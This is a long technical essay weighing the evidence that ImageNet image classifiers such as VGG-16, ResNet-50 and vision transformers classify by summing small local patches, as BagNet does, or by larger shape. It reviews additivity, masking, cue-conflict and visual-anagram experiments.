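### Photographs turned into textures

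A patch-summing model gives the same answer when someone rearranges the patches. Testing an ordinary network for this is awkward because, as with the shuffled squares of Burgert and colleagues, the cuts damage local features too. Brendel and Bethge instead used a texture-synthesis algorithm that Bethge had developed with Leon Gatys and Alexander Ecker. It runs a photograph through a network and records, for each pair of maps in a layer, how strongly the two respond at the same positions. With $F_i(p)$ for the value of map $i$ at position $p$, the record is a table called the Gram matrix:

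$$G_{ij}=\sum_{p}F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

Each Gram matrix sums over all positions in the picture, so it shows which features occur together but not where. The algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its Gram matrices match those of the photograph. The result contains recognisable pieces of the original, scattered about.

People find many of the texturised images hard to identify, but VGG-16 scored 79.4% on them, compared with 90.1% on the original photographs. Brendel and Bethge conclude that VGG-16, unlike people, does not depend on piecing together an object's overall shape.

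This is the most striking of the five results, and it shows that VGG-16 can classify images without the layout of the whole picture. It is weaker evidence that the features are as small as BagNet's, because units in the later layers of VGG-16 have receptive fields of up to 212 pixels, and a Gram matrix from one of those layers can preserve a fairly large structure while discarding its position. The standard version of the algorithm also takes its statistics from a VGG network. An image built to match those statistics is likely to preserve the very information a VGG network uses, which makes the test somewhat circular.

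The method doesn't work for ResNets and DenseNets, two later designs. Brendel and Bethge suggest that this may be because those networks combine distant parts of the image more, which would count against their thesis for the more accurate networks. *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (2021) offers a different explanation. Each block of a ResNet adds its output to its input, so a value that is already large tends to stay large or grow. A few of these large values then dominate the Gram matrices. If that is why the synthesis fails, the failure is weak evidence about whether a ResNet uses shape, and the texturised images are evidence about VGG-16 alone.

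### Whether the evidence adds up

The additivity test examines the summing itself. Suppose we change several separate parts of an image. Write $\ell(x)$ for the logit of one class on image $x$, and $\delta_i$ for the $i$-th change. In a BagNet with patches $q$ pixels wide, as long as the changes lie more than $q$ pixels apart,

$$\ell(x)-\ell\Big(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Big)=\sum_i\Big(\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_i)\Big)$$

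The left side is the drop in the logit when we make all the changes at once. The right side is the sum of the drops when we make each change alone. The two are equal because the logit is the average of the patch scores, and no patch is wide enough to overlap two of the changes, so each change affects a different set of scores.

In the earlier typewriter example, four patches scored 5, 4, 3 and 2 for "typewriter". If a patch scores 0 once we paint it grey, painting over the keys lowers the average by 1.25, painting over the roller lowers it by 1, and painting over both lowers it by 2.25, the sum of the two. Suppose a network also adds a bonus of 1 to the logit whenever keys and a roller appear together. Painting over the keys then lowers the logit by 2.25, because the bonus disappears too, and painting over the roller lowers it by 2. These drops add up to 4.25, but painting over both lowers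 the logit by only 3.25. This mismatch shows that the network uses the combination.

Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid of squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour. This masks about a quarter of the image and leaves a gap of one square between neighbouring masks. They then computed the correlation between the drop in the logit when all the masks were applied together and the sum of the drops when each was applied alone. They repeated this for several square sizes and networks. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than about 30 pixels apart, which is close to the patch width of BagNet-33. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interactions at these distances.

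This is the best of the five comparisons because it tests how a network combines evidence as well as what answer it gives. However, a correlation does not test equality. If masking everything at once always caused exactly half the sum of the separate drops, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though the two quantities were far from equal. The size of the squares also sets the distance between them, so the test cannot separate the effect of distance from the effect of masking larger pieces.

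The third weakness is the masks. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, removed 16-by-16-pixel squares from ImageNet photographs by painting them black. ResNet-50's predictions then shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because it classified the pattern of squares. Other ways of filling the squares led to similar conclusions. A regular grid of flat squares could have the same effect in the additivity test, where the full grid appears only when all the masks are in place. This effect would be counted as an interaction between parts of the photograph. The extra interactions measured in deeper networks may therefore come partly from the grid, and those networks may be closer to summing patches than the test results imply. It is harder to attribute VGG-16's near-additivity to the masks.

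More recent work measures a closely related quantity. With only two changes, the equation rearranges to

$$\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_1)-\ell(x+\delta_2)+\ell(x+\delta_1+\delta_2)=0$$

In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the interaction between pairs of patches while varying the number of other patches visible, which is called the "order" of the interaction. In both convolutional networks and vision transformers, they found strong interactions when very few other patches were visible and when nearly all were, and weaker ones in between.

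The strong low-order interactions fit a network that gets much of its evidence from simple, local combinations. The strong high-order ones are harder to explain if the network only sums evidence from separate patches, but they don't rule that out. Order measures the amount of context, not the distance between patches, so two neighbouring patches can have a high-order interaction. Deng and colleagues also suggest scoring an image by the log-odds of its label, which depend on every class's logit through the softmax. By that measure, even a BagNet would show some interaction between distant patches.

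### Masking the patches that BagNet ranks highest

For the fifth comparison, Brendel and Bethge used BagNet's heatmaps to choose which parts of an image to hide from another network. They masked the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels with the highest scores, about 13% of the image, and recorded the probability that the other network still gave to its leading class. They then did the same with four attribution methods, which have an advantage over BagNet's heatmaps because they use the tested network's own weights to calculate how much each pixel contributed to its output. A lower probability means that the masked squares mattered more to the tested network.

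| Ranking of squares | VGG-16 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.369 | 0.589 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.250 | 0.515 |
| ε-LRP | 0.326 | 0.571 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.162 | 0.423 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.158 | 0.339 |
| BagNet-17 | 0.151 | 0.326 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.193 | 0.359 |

For DenseNet-169, all three BagNets beat all four attribution methods by a wide margin. For VGG-16, BagNet-9 and BagNet-17 narrowly beat DeepLIFT, but BagNet-33 does not. BagNet-33 gives the least useful heatmap of the three, which is a little odd because its logits correlate best with VGG-16's. Perhaps smaller patches locate the evidence more precisely.

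The experiments of Jain and colleagues raise a doubt here too. ResNet-50 quickly changed its predictions even when they hid the least relevant regions first. When they hid the regions that various explanations ranked highest, the predictions changed about as fast as they did with a random ranking. In Brendel and Bethge's test the rankings clearly differ, so damage from the masks cannot fully explain the results. But the heatmaps may also differ in how they arrange the masks, which could account for part of BagNet's lead. Neighbouring BagNet patches overlap and tend to score alike, so the hidden squares probably form solid blocks, whereas some attribution methods produce scattered dots.

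Jain and colleagues also point to a cleaner method, which is to use a vision transformer and leave out some of the image's squares instead of painting over them. The predictions then stay much more stable. Repeating the BagNet comparison this way would remove most of the doubt about the masks.

Even a clear result would show only that the same parts of an image matter to both networks. A dog's head, for example, is likely to matter both to a network that recognises fur and to one that recognises the outline of a muzzle.

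### How far Brendel and Bethge go

Brendel and Bethge claim that progress since the older systems came mostly from better tuning, but they are more cautious in their discussion. There they write that the decisions of many ImageNet networks follow a similar strategy "at least in part", and that signs of patch-summing are present "to varying degrees". They consider VGG-16 particularly close to a bag-of-features model, and take the results for deeper networks as a sign that these networks use larger spatial relationships. Brendel told Quanta Magazine that deep learning had made a leap, but that "the leap is not as far as some people may have hoped".

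The cautious version seems about right that the features are small, but the five comparisons provide much less evidence on whether they are many and weak. Additivity means that the evidence forms a sum, which can have three large terms or 500 small ones. The masking test points slightly towards fewer, stronger features. If hundreds of patches contributed equally, hiding 13% of the image should remove roughly 13% of the evidence, yet it cut VGG-16's confidence in its leading class to 0.151. This is only weak evidence, because the softmax can turn a modest drop in a logit into a large drop in probability, and the masks themselves interfere with classification.

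An independent comparison of the networks' internal units gives some further support for the claim about size. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) repainted photographs with artificial textures and estimated how many of the 2,048 units in the last layer respond alike to images that share a texture, and how many to images that share a shape. ResNet-50 had 692 texture units and 349 shape units, compared with 825 and 284 for BagNet-33. BagNet-9 had 276 shape units even though it can't detect an outline wider than nine pixels. Most of ResNet-50's "shape" units may therefore respond to short pieces of contour, which the repainting preserves. The networks differ less on this measure than one might expect, although the number of units doesn't show how much each one affects the prediction.

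### Whether local features are easier to learn

The argument from sufficiency is much stronger if networks find local features first, and there are plausible reasons to think they do. Quanta Magazine notes that far more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's boundary, and that a network's first layers already detect lines and edges. Geirhos said in The Register that an object's shape is much bigger than a local pattern and changes a lot with the viewpoint.

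Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, provide a theoretical version. One model, the teacher, labels the data, and another, the student, learns from $P$ labelled examples. The student's error falls as

$$\epsilon\sim P^{-\beta}$$

Halving the student's error takes $2^{1/\beta}$ times as many examples, which is four times as many if $\beta$ is 0.5 and about a thousand times as many if $\beta$ is 0.1. Learning from large inputs is often impractical because $\beta$ shrinks as the input grows. But Favero and colleagues found that when the teacher's rule depends on pieces of the input smaller than the student's filters, $\beta$ depends on the filter size and not on the size of the whole input.

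So a local rule can remain learnable in a large image. But the result applies to a simplified model of a network, and the advantage comes from the student's small filters. BagNet fits that description better than ResNet-50, which can use the whole image and might not learn the local rule.

The most direct evidence on what networks learn first comes from Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*. They selected ten random patches in each image and masked them in every combination to measure interactions, which are effects that appear only when a particular set of patches is visible together, such as a dog's nose, tongue and cheek. The order of an interaction is the number of patches in the set. During training, AlexNet, VGG and other networks first lost the medium- and high-order interactions that came from their random starting weights,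 and kept mainly low-order ones. They later learned interactions of increasing order, beginning at about the time the gap between training and test loss started to grow.

The networks therefore learned simple combinations first, and the later, more complex ones seem to have contributed to overfitting. This supports the claim that networks learn simple evidence early, but simple evidence need not come from a small area, since two patches from opposite corners of an image also form a low-order interaction. The image datasets were also small, and Ren and colleagues did not test ImageNet at full size.

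Results on ImageNet are mixed. Islam and colleagues found that ResNet-50's last layer was most sensitive to texture at the beginning of training and shifted towards shape over 90 passes through the data. They also trained a small extra network to draw each object's silhouette from ResNet-50's internal maps, and scored the drawings out of 100 for overlap with the true silhouette. The drawings scored 58.0 with an untrained ResNet-50, 77.1 after ten passes and 79.4 at the end of training, so nearly 90% of the improvement came in the first ninth of training.

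Information about the outline is therefore available early, although the classifier may not use it. Ten passes also amount to about 12 million image presentations, and the network could easily learn local features first within that period.

Luo and colleagues found that the area influencing a unit in a network for labelling street scenes grew during training from about 100 pixels across to about 150, out of a possible 505. The narrow starting area came from random initial weights, before the network had learned anything, so the growth suggests that training on this task rewarded a wider view. ImageNet training might not have the same effect, because labelling every pixel of a street may demand more context than naming one object.

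Some features may also be easier for a network to extract for reasons that have little to do with their being small. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate how reliably a feature predicts the class from how easily a network can extract it. They trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square, each with a colour that hinted at the class. When the two colours were equally reliable, the network relied more on the shape that covered more pixels. When the size difference was large enough, it relied too heavily on the larger shape even if that shape's colour was less reliable.

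By this account, fur is easy to learn because it covers much of the animal, even though a single tuft fits inside a patch, and a large plain background is easy for the same reason. A flamingo's beak also fits inside a patch, but it occurs once and covers few pixels, so it should be harder to learn. Hermann and colleagues therefore give a good reason to expect networks to learn repeated local patterns early, but not small features in general.

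## The case that ordinary networks use larger structure as well

Brendel and Bethge point out that a network can do well on ImageNet using only small patches. A network that sees the whole picture may still use larger structure. Even where patches give the right answer, larger structure can make the network more confident in it and so reduce its loss.

### What agreement between two networks can show

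Any two accurate networks will often agree, which is why the similar scores and errors of BagNet and ordinary networks are weak evidence of a shared strategy. The amount of agreement to expect by chance is easy to calculate. If one network is right on a share $a$ of the images, the other on a share $b$, and their errors are unrelated, they are both right or both wrong on a share

$$p_{\text{chance}} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

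With top-5 accuracies of 87.6% for BagNet-33 and 90.1% for VGG-16, that comes to 80%. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, measures how much of the remaining room the observed agreement fills:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If the two networks agreed on 90% of images, $\kappa$ would be only about 0.5. Even this agreement beyond chance could come from photographs that are hard for any network.

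A stronger comparison would need a network that is as accurate as BagNet-33 but sees the whole image, such as a ResNet-50 whose training stopped early. If BagNet-33 shared more of VGG-16's specific mistakes than this network did, such as calling a cleaver an apple, that would be good evidence that BagNet-33 and VGG-16 work alike. If it shared no more of them, accuracy alone could explain the agreement.

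### The accuracy gap and the trend with depth

The difference in accuracy is harder to dismiss. Even after Xiang and colleagues retrained both networks, ResNet-50 led BagNet-33 by about seven points of top-1 accuracy. This means that ResNet-50 was right and BagNet-33 was wrong on at least about 7% of the test images. On those images, ResNet-50 presumably used something that BagNet-33 could not get from its patches. This might be the object's shape, or it might be a combination of distant details in any layout, such as a beak somewhere and water somewhere else.

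The accuracy gap between BagNet-33 and ResNet-50 puts a minimum on how often ResNet-50 uses more than patches, but not a maximum, because it only reflects images on which patches fail. On images that BagNet-33 also gets right, ResNet-50 could be using patches, larger structure or both, and its accuracy would be the same. BagNet-33 gives about nine right answers for every ten of ResNet-50's, which is compatible with ResNet-50 relying mostly on local evidence but does not show that it does.

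The trend with depth also suggests that ordinary networks use larger structure. Deeper networks were less additive in Brendel and Bethge's tests, and masking small patches affected them less. After masking the 100 small squares that BagNet-17 ranked highest, the average probability of the leading class was 0.151 for VGG-16, 0.263 for ResNet-50 and 0.371 for ResNet-152. Brendel and Bethge suggest that larger structure could explain this, but deeper networks may also pick up more local details and so have more left when some are masked. The loss of additivity is better evidence, although the masks may account for part of it.

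### Silhouettes, outlines and glass animals

Before BagNet existed, psychologists had tested whether networks use shape and reached different conclusions. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) found in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* that networks trained on photographs become sensitive to small variations in shape and can predict human judgments of it. Their networks correctly named about 40% of objects shown as black silhouettes and 80–90% of the same objects shown as full-colour drawings.

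Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested what kind of shape networks use. VGG-19's first answer was wrong for all 20 glass figurines and all 40 outline drawings, which people name easily. It did better on 40 black silhouettes, with the right label among its top five answers for 20 of them. For a bear silhouette made mostly of straight lines, its answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but aren't shaped like a bear.

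This led Baker and colleagues to suspect that VGG-19 recognised short stretches of contour and ignored how they fit together. They took six silhouettes that the network could name and altered them in two ways:

| Version of the six silhouettes | VGG-19 (right label in top five) | People (shown for one second) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged, contours mostly kept | 5 of 6 | 23% correct |
| Overall shape kept, edges made jagged | 0 of 6 | 92% correct |

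The contrast with people is striking, but it rests on only six silhouettes. The arrangement of the parts also mattered somewhat to VGG-19, which on average gave the right label a probability 2.26 times higher when the parts were in place. VGG-19 is a close relative of VGG-16, which Brendel and Bethge found to be particularly similar to a bag-of-features model, so the result may not apply to deeper networks. Silhouettes are also unusual images for a network trained on photographs. VGG-19 recognised 20 of the black figures, but only seven when the same shapes were white on a black background.

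Baker and colleagues also describe "the latency problem". A network may encode an object's shape and still base its answer on something else, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that it lacks information about shape.

### Scrambling features instead of pixels

Shuffling squares of an image damages its local features. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) avoided this problem in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* by shuffling features inside the network instead. They trained a base network with a small receptive field and then fixed its weights. A second network received the base network's feature maps and could combine features from across the whole image. Moving the features changes their layout but leaves the content of each patch intact.

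Farahat and colleagues used three datasets: ImageNet, a set of animal photographs, and a set of hand-drawn sketches, which contain no surface texture. With the features in their proper places, the follow-up network improved accuracy modestly on the two sets of photographs and greatly on the sketches. A version with only 1 by 1 filters, which adds depth without a wider view, helped only slightly. When they trained the follow-up network on features in a fixed scrambled order, the improvement disappeared for both sets of photographs and shrank for the sketches.

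This helps interpret the gap between BagNet and ResNet-50. If a wider view helped only by combining details from different parts of the picture, in whatever layout, some of the improvement should have remained after the scrambling. On ImageNet none did, so the benefit seems to come from how the features are arranged.

Arrangement mattered much more for some ImageNet classes than for others. For each class that the network recognised reliably, Farahat and colleagues calculated what share of its F1 score remained after scrambling. (The F1 score combines how many images of a class the network finds with how often it is right when it names that class.) With 11-pixel features, the share ranged from 5% to 91%. Zebras, brain coral and rapeseed fields were among the classes least affected, and water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most affected. An overall figure for a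 network's reliance on local features therefore averages over classes that it recognises in very different ways.

The internal responses of a network with 11-pixel receptive fields resembled those of the full-view network less on the classes that depended most on arrangement than on other classes. We would expect this if the full-view network uses layout where layout is informative. However, the 11-pixel network is also less accurate on those classes, which could explain some of the difference.

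Farahat and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks use arrangement to build features of intermediate size, such as the side view of a horse's head. They found no evidence that the networks combine these features into a global shape. Even for sketches, widening the base network's receptive field beyond 47 pixels had little effect. A 47-pixel square covers about 4% of the image and is not much wider than a BagNet-33 patch. Farahat and colleagues therefore concede much to Brendel and Bethge on the size of the features.

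Farahat and colleagues' cropping experiment is less favourable to the claim that the features are weak. They cropped each image repeatedly, enlarging the crop to full size each time, until the network no longer recognised it. The full-view network could recognise smaller crops than the 11-pixel network could, and a zebra's face or some of its stripes could be enough. A wider view therefore seems to give a network stronger individual features, so it needs fewer of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 11-pixel network, because after enlargement an 11-pixel patch covers even less of the animal.

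### Shape that the output does not use

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested whether shape can be read from a network's inner layers. It used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The researchers fixed the weights of networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier to name the shape from a late layer's output. Guessing among the 16 possible shapes would give 6.25% accuracy. The classifier reached 77.9% with AlexNet's last convolutional layer and 66.2% with ResNet-50's. Yet ResNet-50's own answers matched the shape in only 16.3% of these images and the texture in 41.1%.

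So the inner layers contain much more information about shape than the network's answers reflect, but it is less clear how much of it concerns whole objects. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer still records where each feature lies, so the added classifier could have assembled the shape itself from local pieces of contour. Accuracy on shape fell after ResNet-50 averaged over positions, which fits that explanation. The images are also a doubtful test of global shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that networks' success on the shapes in such images correlates with their success on edges but hardly at all with their success on silhouettes.

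The silhouettes that Islam and colleagues drew from ResNet-50's internal maps are weaker evidence than they first appear. They scored almost 80 out of 100 with the weights from ImageNet training left unchanged, and training the whole network for the task raised the score only to 82.2. But a silhouette can come from many local decisions about whether each spot looks more like fur or grass, with no knowledge of the overall outline. Two results support this explanation. Silhouettes based only on the units most sensitive to texture were better than those based only on the units most sensitive to shape, and the score fell to 45.7 when Islam and colleagues repainted the photographs with unrelated textures.

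Convolutional networks can learn large shapes when the task requires it. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made of many copies of a small one. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it faster. If networks trained on ImageNet make little use of global shape, the reason probably has more to do with which features help classify ImageNet images than with what convolutional networks can represent.

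### Transformers with missing or shuffled squares

The tests described so far concern convolutional networks. Even the early layers of a vision transformer can relate opposite corners of the picture, and its description of each square of the picture includes numbers that encode the square's position. When vision transformers became popular in 2021, many researchers expected these properties to make them better at using global structure.

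*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) tested image classifiers by blacking out random squares in ImageNet photographs. With half of each image missing, a transformer called DeiT-S still classified 70% of the photographs correctly, while a ResNet-50 of similar size scored 0.1%, no better than guessing. A larger transformer classified 37% correctly with 90% of each image missing.

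Much of that difference probably comes from the black squares themselves, which Jain and colleagues found distort ResNet-50's predictions. A score at chance level suggests that the black squares overwhelmed whatever evidence was left. The transformer may have succeeded by inferring the object from the layout of the remaining squares, or a few of those squares may have contained enough local evidence to identify the class. Removing squares at random can't distinguish these explanations, because the remaining squares stay in their original places.

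Shuffling the squares separates these possibilities, and the results count against the expectation that transformers depend on layout. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, rearranged photographs in blocks that matched the transformer's own grid, so that no cut ran through a square. The networks remained far more accurate than chance and were sometimes highly confident about pictures that people could not recognise. Naseer and colleagues report that transformers withstand such shuffling better than convolutional networks, and count this as a strength. But a network that gives the same answer after the shuffle is behaving like a bag-of-features model, at least on that image.

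Qin and colleagues then trained a transformer entirely on shuffled photographs. It reached 79.1% on ordinary ImageNet images, only about five points below the same network trained normally. On artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, such as cartoons, the gap was 17 points, nearly half of the normal network's accuracy. The features that survive shuffling are therefore nearly enough for photographs but much less useful when the style changes, which is why Qin and colleagues call them "non-robust". But a change of style is a large change to the image, so this result doesn't show that tiny changes to the pixels would destroy these features.

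Like BagNet, the training experiment shows what information is sufficient to classify images. The tests on normally trained transformers are better evidence of what those networks use. Neither shows that transformers simply add up the evidence from separate patches, because a transformer can still respond to a combination of features, such as a trunk and a tusk in the same picture, regardless of where they appear.

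Some of the reliance on features without layout also seems avoidable. Qin and colleagues added a penalty that discouraged confident answers on images in which they had rotated each square separately. Accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.2% on normal photographs, and from 50.8% to 52.4% on images with noise, blur and similar damage.

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) object that shuffling creates artificial edges and mixes pieces of the object with the background. They bend the image smoothly instead, and find that transformers generally keep more of their accuracy than convolutional networks under both this distortion and blur.

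### The same pieces arranged as two objects

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test so far of whether classifiers use whole-object shape. It uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A classifier that ignored the arrangement would have the same evidence for both pictures, so it could name at most one of them correctly.

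They produced the pairs with a diffusion model, a program that makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. At each step $t$ the model makes two estimates of the noise to remove. The estimate $\epsilon^{(1)}$ would make the current picture look more like a wolf, and $\epsilon^{(2)}$ would make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant. If $\Pi^{-1}$ puts the pieces back in their original order, the combined estimate is

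$$\epsilon_t=\epsilon^{(1)}+\Pi^{-1}\!\left(\epsilon^{(2)}\right)$$

Repeating this gradually produces pieces that work in both pictures. There are nine kinds of object, and a network scores only if it names both members of a pair, so random guessing would succeed about once in 81 attempts.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks. ResNet-50 named both objects in 16.7% of pairs. The table gives some of the other results:

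| Network | How it learned | ImageNet top-1 | Both objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | class labels | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | class labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

Moving the pieces changes the details along the seams between them, and a network might use those details instead of the overall shape. BagNet's result rules this out. Each piece is 64 pixels wide, so about three-quarters of BagNet-33's patches cross a seam, yet it did little better than chance.

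The two ViT-B/16 transformers have nearly the same design and accuracy on ImageNet, but one scored more than three times as high as the other on the anagrams. Neither design nor ImageNet accuracy can explain that gap. Doshi and colleagues attribute the higher scores to training without labels or with text. Networks trained in these ways also learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, so the amount and variety of data may be part of the reason. Model size alone doesn't seem to be decisive, since EVA-CLIP G/14, a very large image-and-text model, scored 77.8%, the same as the much smaller SigLIP network.

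Training on repainted photographs and adversarial training both made networks choose shape more often in cue-conflict tests, but had little or no effect on the anagram score. A network can evidently come to prefer contours to texture without getting better at relating the parts of an object.

To find out how the successful networks get high anagram scores, Doshi and colleagues restricted each 14-pixel square in DINOv2 to exchanging information only with squares one or two steps away, in one layer at a time. The score dropped sharply when they did this in the middle layers, but allowing exchange only with more distant squares made little difference. The restriction to near neighbours mattered less in the transformer trained on class labels. The high scores therefore depend on relations across the picture, which a BagNet cannot represent.

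The networks' internal responses showed a similar pattern. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, two pictures made of the same pieces produced similar responses even when they showed different animals. By the last layers, sharing pieces no longer mattered, and the responses to two wolves made of different pieces were more alike than those to a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces. In ResNet-50, pictures made of the same pieces produced the most similar responses through the last layer. These results support the local account of ResNet-50 but are strong evidence against extending it to every modern network.

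Small differences between the scores mean little. The scores quoted here all match multiples of 1/72 after rounding, so they probably come from 72 pairs. ResNet-50 and the transformer trained on class labels would then differ by only five pairs. The difference between 24% and 78% is much too large to dismiss because of the small number of pairs.

A good score on anagrams shows that a network *can* use arrangement when local evidence is nearly useless. The same network might still classify ordinary photographs mostly by local features such as fur and beaks, just as ResNet-50 might use outlines even though patches would often be enough. A better test of what SigLIP or DINOv2 normally relies on would be to scramble its internal features on ordinary photographs, as Farahat and colleagues did for convolutional networks. Caution is also needed with chat assistants that accept images. Many use an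 image network like SigLIP, but their answers also depend on how the language model uses that network's output.

Across the 86 networks, the anagram score had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on noisy images, compared with 0.62 for the usual measure of shape preference. Using larger structure may make a network less sensitive to noise, or networks trained on more varied data may be better at both tasks for separate reasons.

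## Whether the local features are texture or pieces of shape

A 33-pixel patch from a photograph of a cat may contain only fur, or it may contain the edge of an ear. BagNet can use either, but a network that relies on fur should fail on different images from one that relies on ears. The fur network should do poorly on a line drawing or a hairless cat, but fairly well on a photograph that has been cut up, because the pieces still show fur. The ear network is more likely to recognize the drawing, but it loses its evidence when a cut goes through the ear.

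Some of the BagNet mistakes that Brendel and Bethge illustrate seem to come from local shape and others from texture. In a photograph of a thimble, BagNet-33 responded to patches that look like parts of a gas mask. In another image, it mistook the surface of a green blanket for guacamole. Researchers have often treated "local" and "texture" as the same thing. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), a review from the group behind the best-known texture experiment, describes BagNet as having "no shape encoding possible". That is true of the outline of a whole cat, but not necessarily of smaller pieces of shape.

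The boundary between texture and shape is also vague. "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale," Nikolaus Kriegeskorte told Quanta Magazine. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout. By that definition, a picture full of bottles is a texture, even though each bottle has a shape and would not be a texture on its own.

### The cue-conflict test

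Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks and people on black silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people on both, but perhaps only because such images were unlike those they were trained on. To avoid this problem, the researchers made more natural-looking images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another.

They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes such as cat, bottle and airplane, and 48 texture images, three per class. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, while those for manufactured objects often showed many copies of the object side by side. All four networks in the study classified every source image correctly. A style-transfer program then combined pairs of photographs and texture images, keeping the contours of the object while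 matching the Gram matrices of the texture image, the same statistics that Brendel and Bethge used to scramble photographs. This produced 1,280 images, including a cat with the skin of an elephant.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. For the networks, the researchers converted the 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16. If $n_s$ answers name the class that supplied the shape and $n_t$ name the class that supplied the texture, the score is

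$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Answers that match neither class do not count. People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these networks classify objects by local texture rather than global shape. They also trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which each photograph was redrawn in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface patterns no longer predicted the class. This raised the network's shape bias to 81%, so the preference for texture comes largely from the training images rather than the network's design. But as the visual anagrams showed, this kind of training does little to help a network relate the parts of an object.

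### Problems with the images and the score

Kim and colleagues object first that the texture images also contain shape. A texture image full of bottles includes the bottles' contours, and a network that recognises those contours is credited with using texture. In their tests, networks' accuracy on the texture half of the images was correlated with their accuracy on outlines and silhouettes, which suggests that texture and shape are not cleanly separated. Burgert and colleagues make the same objection and add that the textures also contain colour. This is the most damaging objection for the question of what patches contain, because some of the answers counted as texture may be responses to local shape.

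The two cues are also unequal in strength. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in these images, they got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. A neutral score for people is therefore well above 50%. Suppose someone recognises each cue at these rates, independently of the other, and picks at random when both are visible. That person would score

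$$\frac{0.78\times0.58+\tfrac12\times0.78\times0.42}{0.78\times0.58+0.22\times0.42+0.78\times0.42}\approx 71\%$$

without preferring shape at all. The actual score of 95.9% is far above this, so people do seem to prefer shape, but by less than a comparison with 50% implies.

The imbalance probably favours texture for networks. Burgert and colleagues point out that style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object. A network that averages over positions therefore receives texture evidence from the whole picture but shape evidence from only part of it. They also suspect that the silhouette icons on the response buttons made people more likely to choose shape.

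Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. A training method can therefore raise the shape bias just by making the network worse at recognising texture.

Kim and colleagues also object to limiting the possible answers to a few classes. With that limit, the convolutional networks they tested named the shape in 20% of the images and the texture in 30%, on average. With all 1,000 labels available, they named the shape in 4% and the texture in 21%. Removing the limit therefore lowers the shape bias from 40% to about 16%, which makes the networks look more biased towards texture. But without the limit, the networks' first answer matched neither cue in about three-quarters of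 the images, and a preference measured on the remaining quarter is weak evidence of how they classify ordinary photographs.

### Testing each cue separately

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which presents shape and texture in separate images. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and cheetah. To make a shape image, the researchers isolated the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its boundary, and rearranged them. People identified 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images.

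The score depends on how high the right label ranks among all of a network's possible answers. If $r_i$ is its rank for image $i$, the sensitivity to a cue over $N$ images is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A label contributes 1 if it ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second and 0.01 if it ranks hundredth. Unlike the shape bias, this measure allows a network to score well on both cues or badly on both.

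| Network | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| BagNet-17 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
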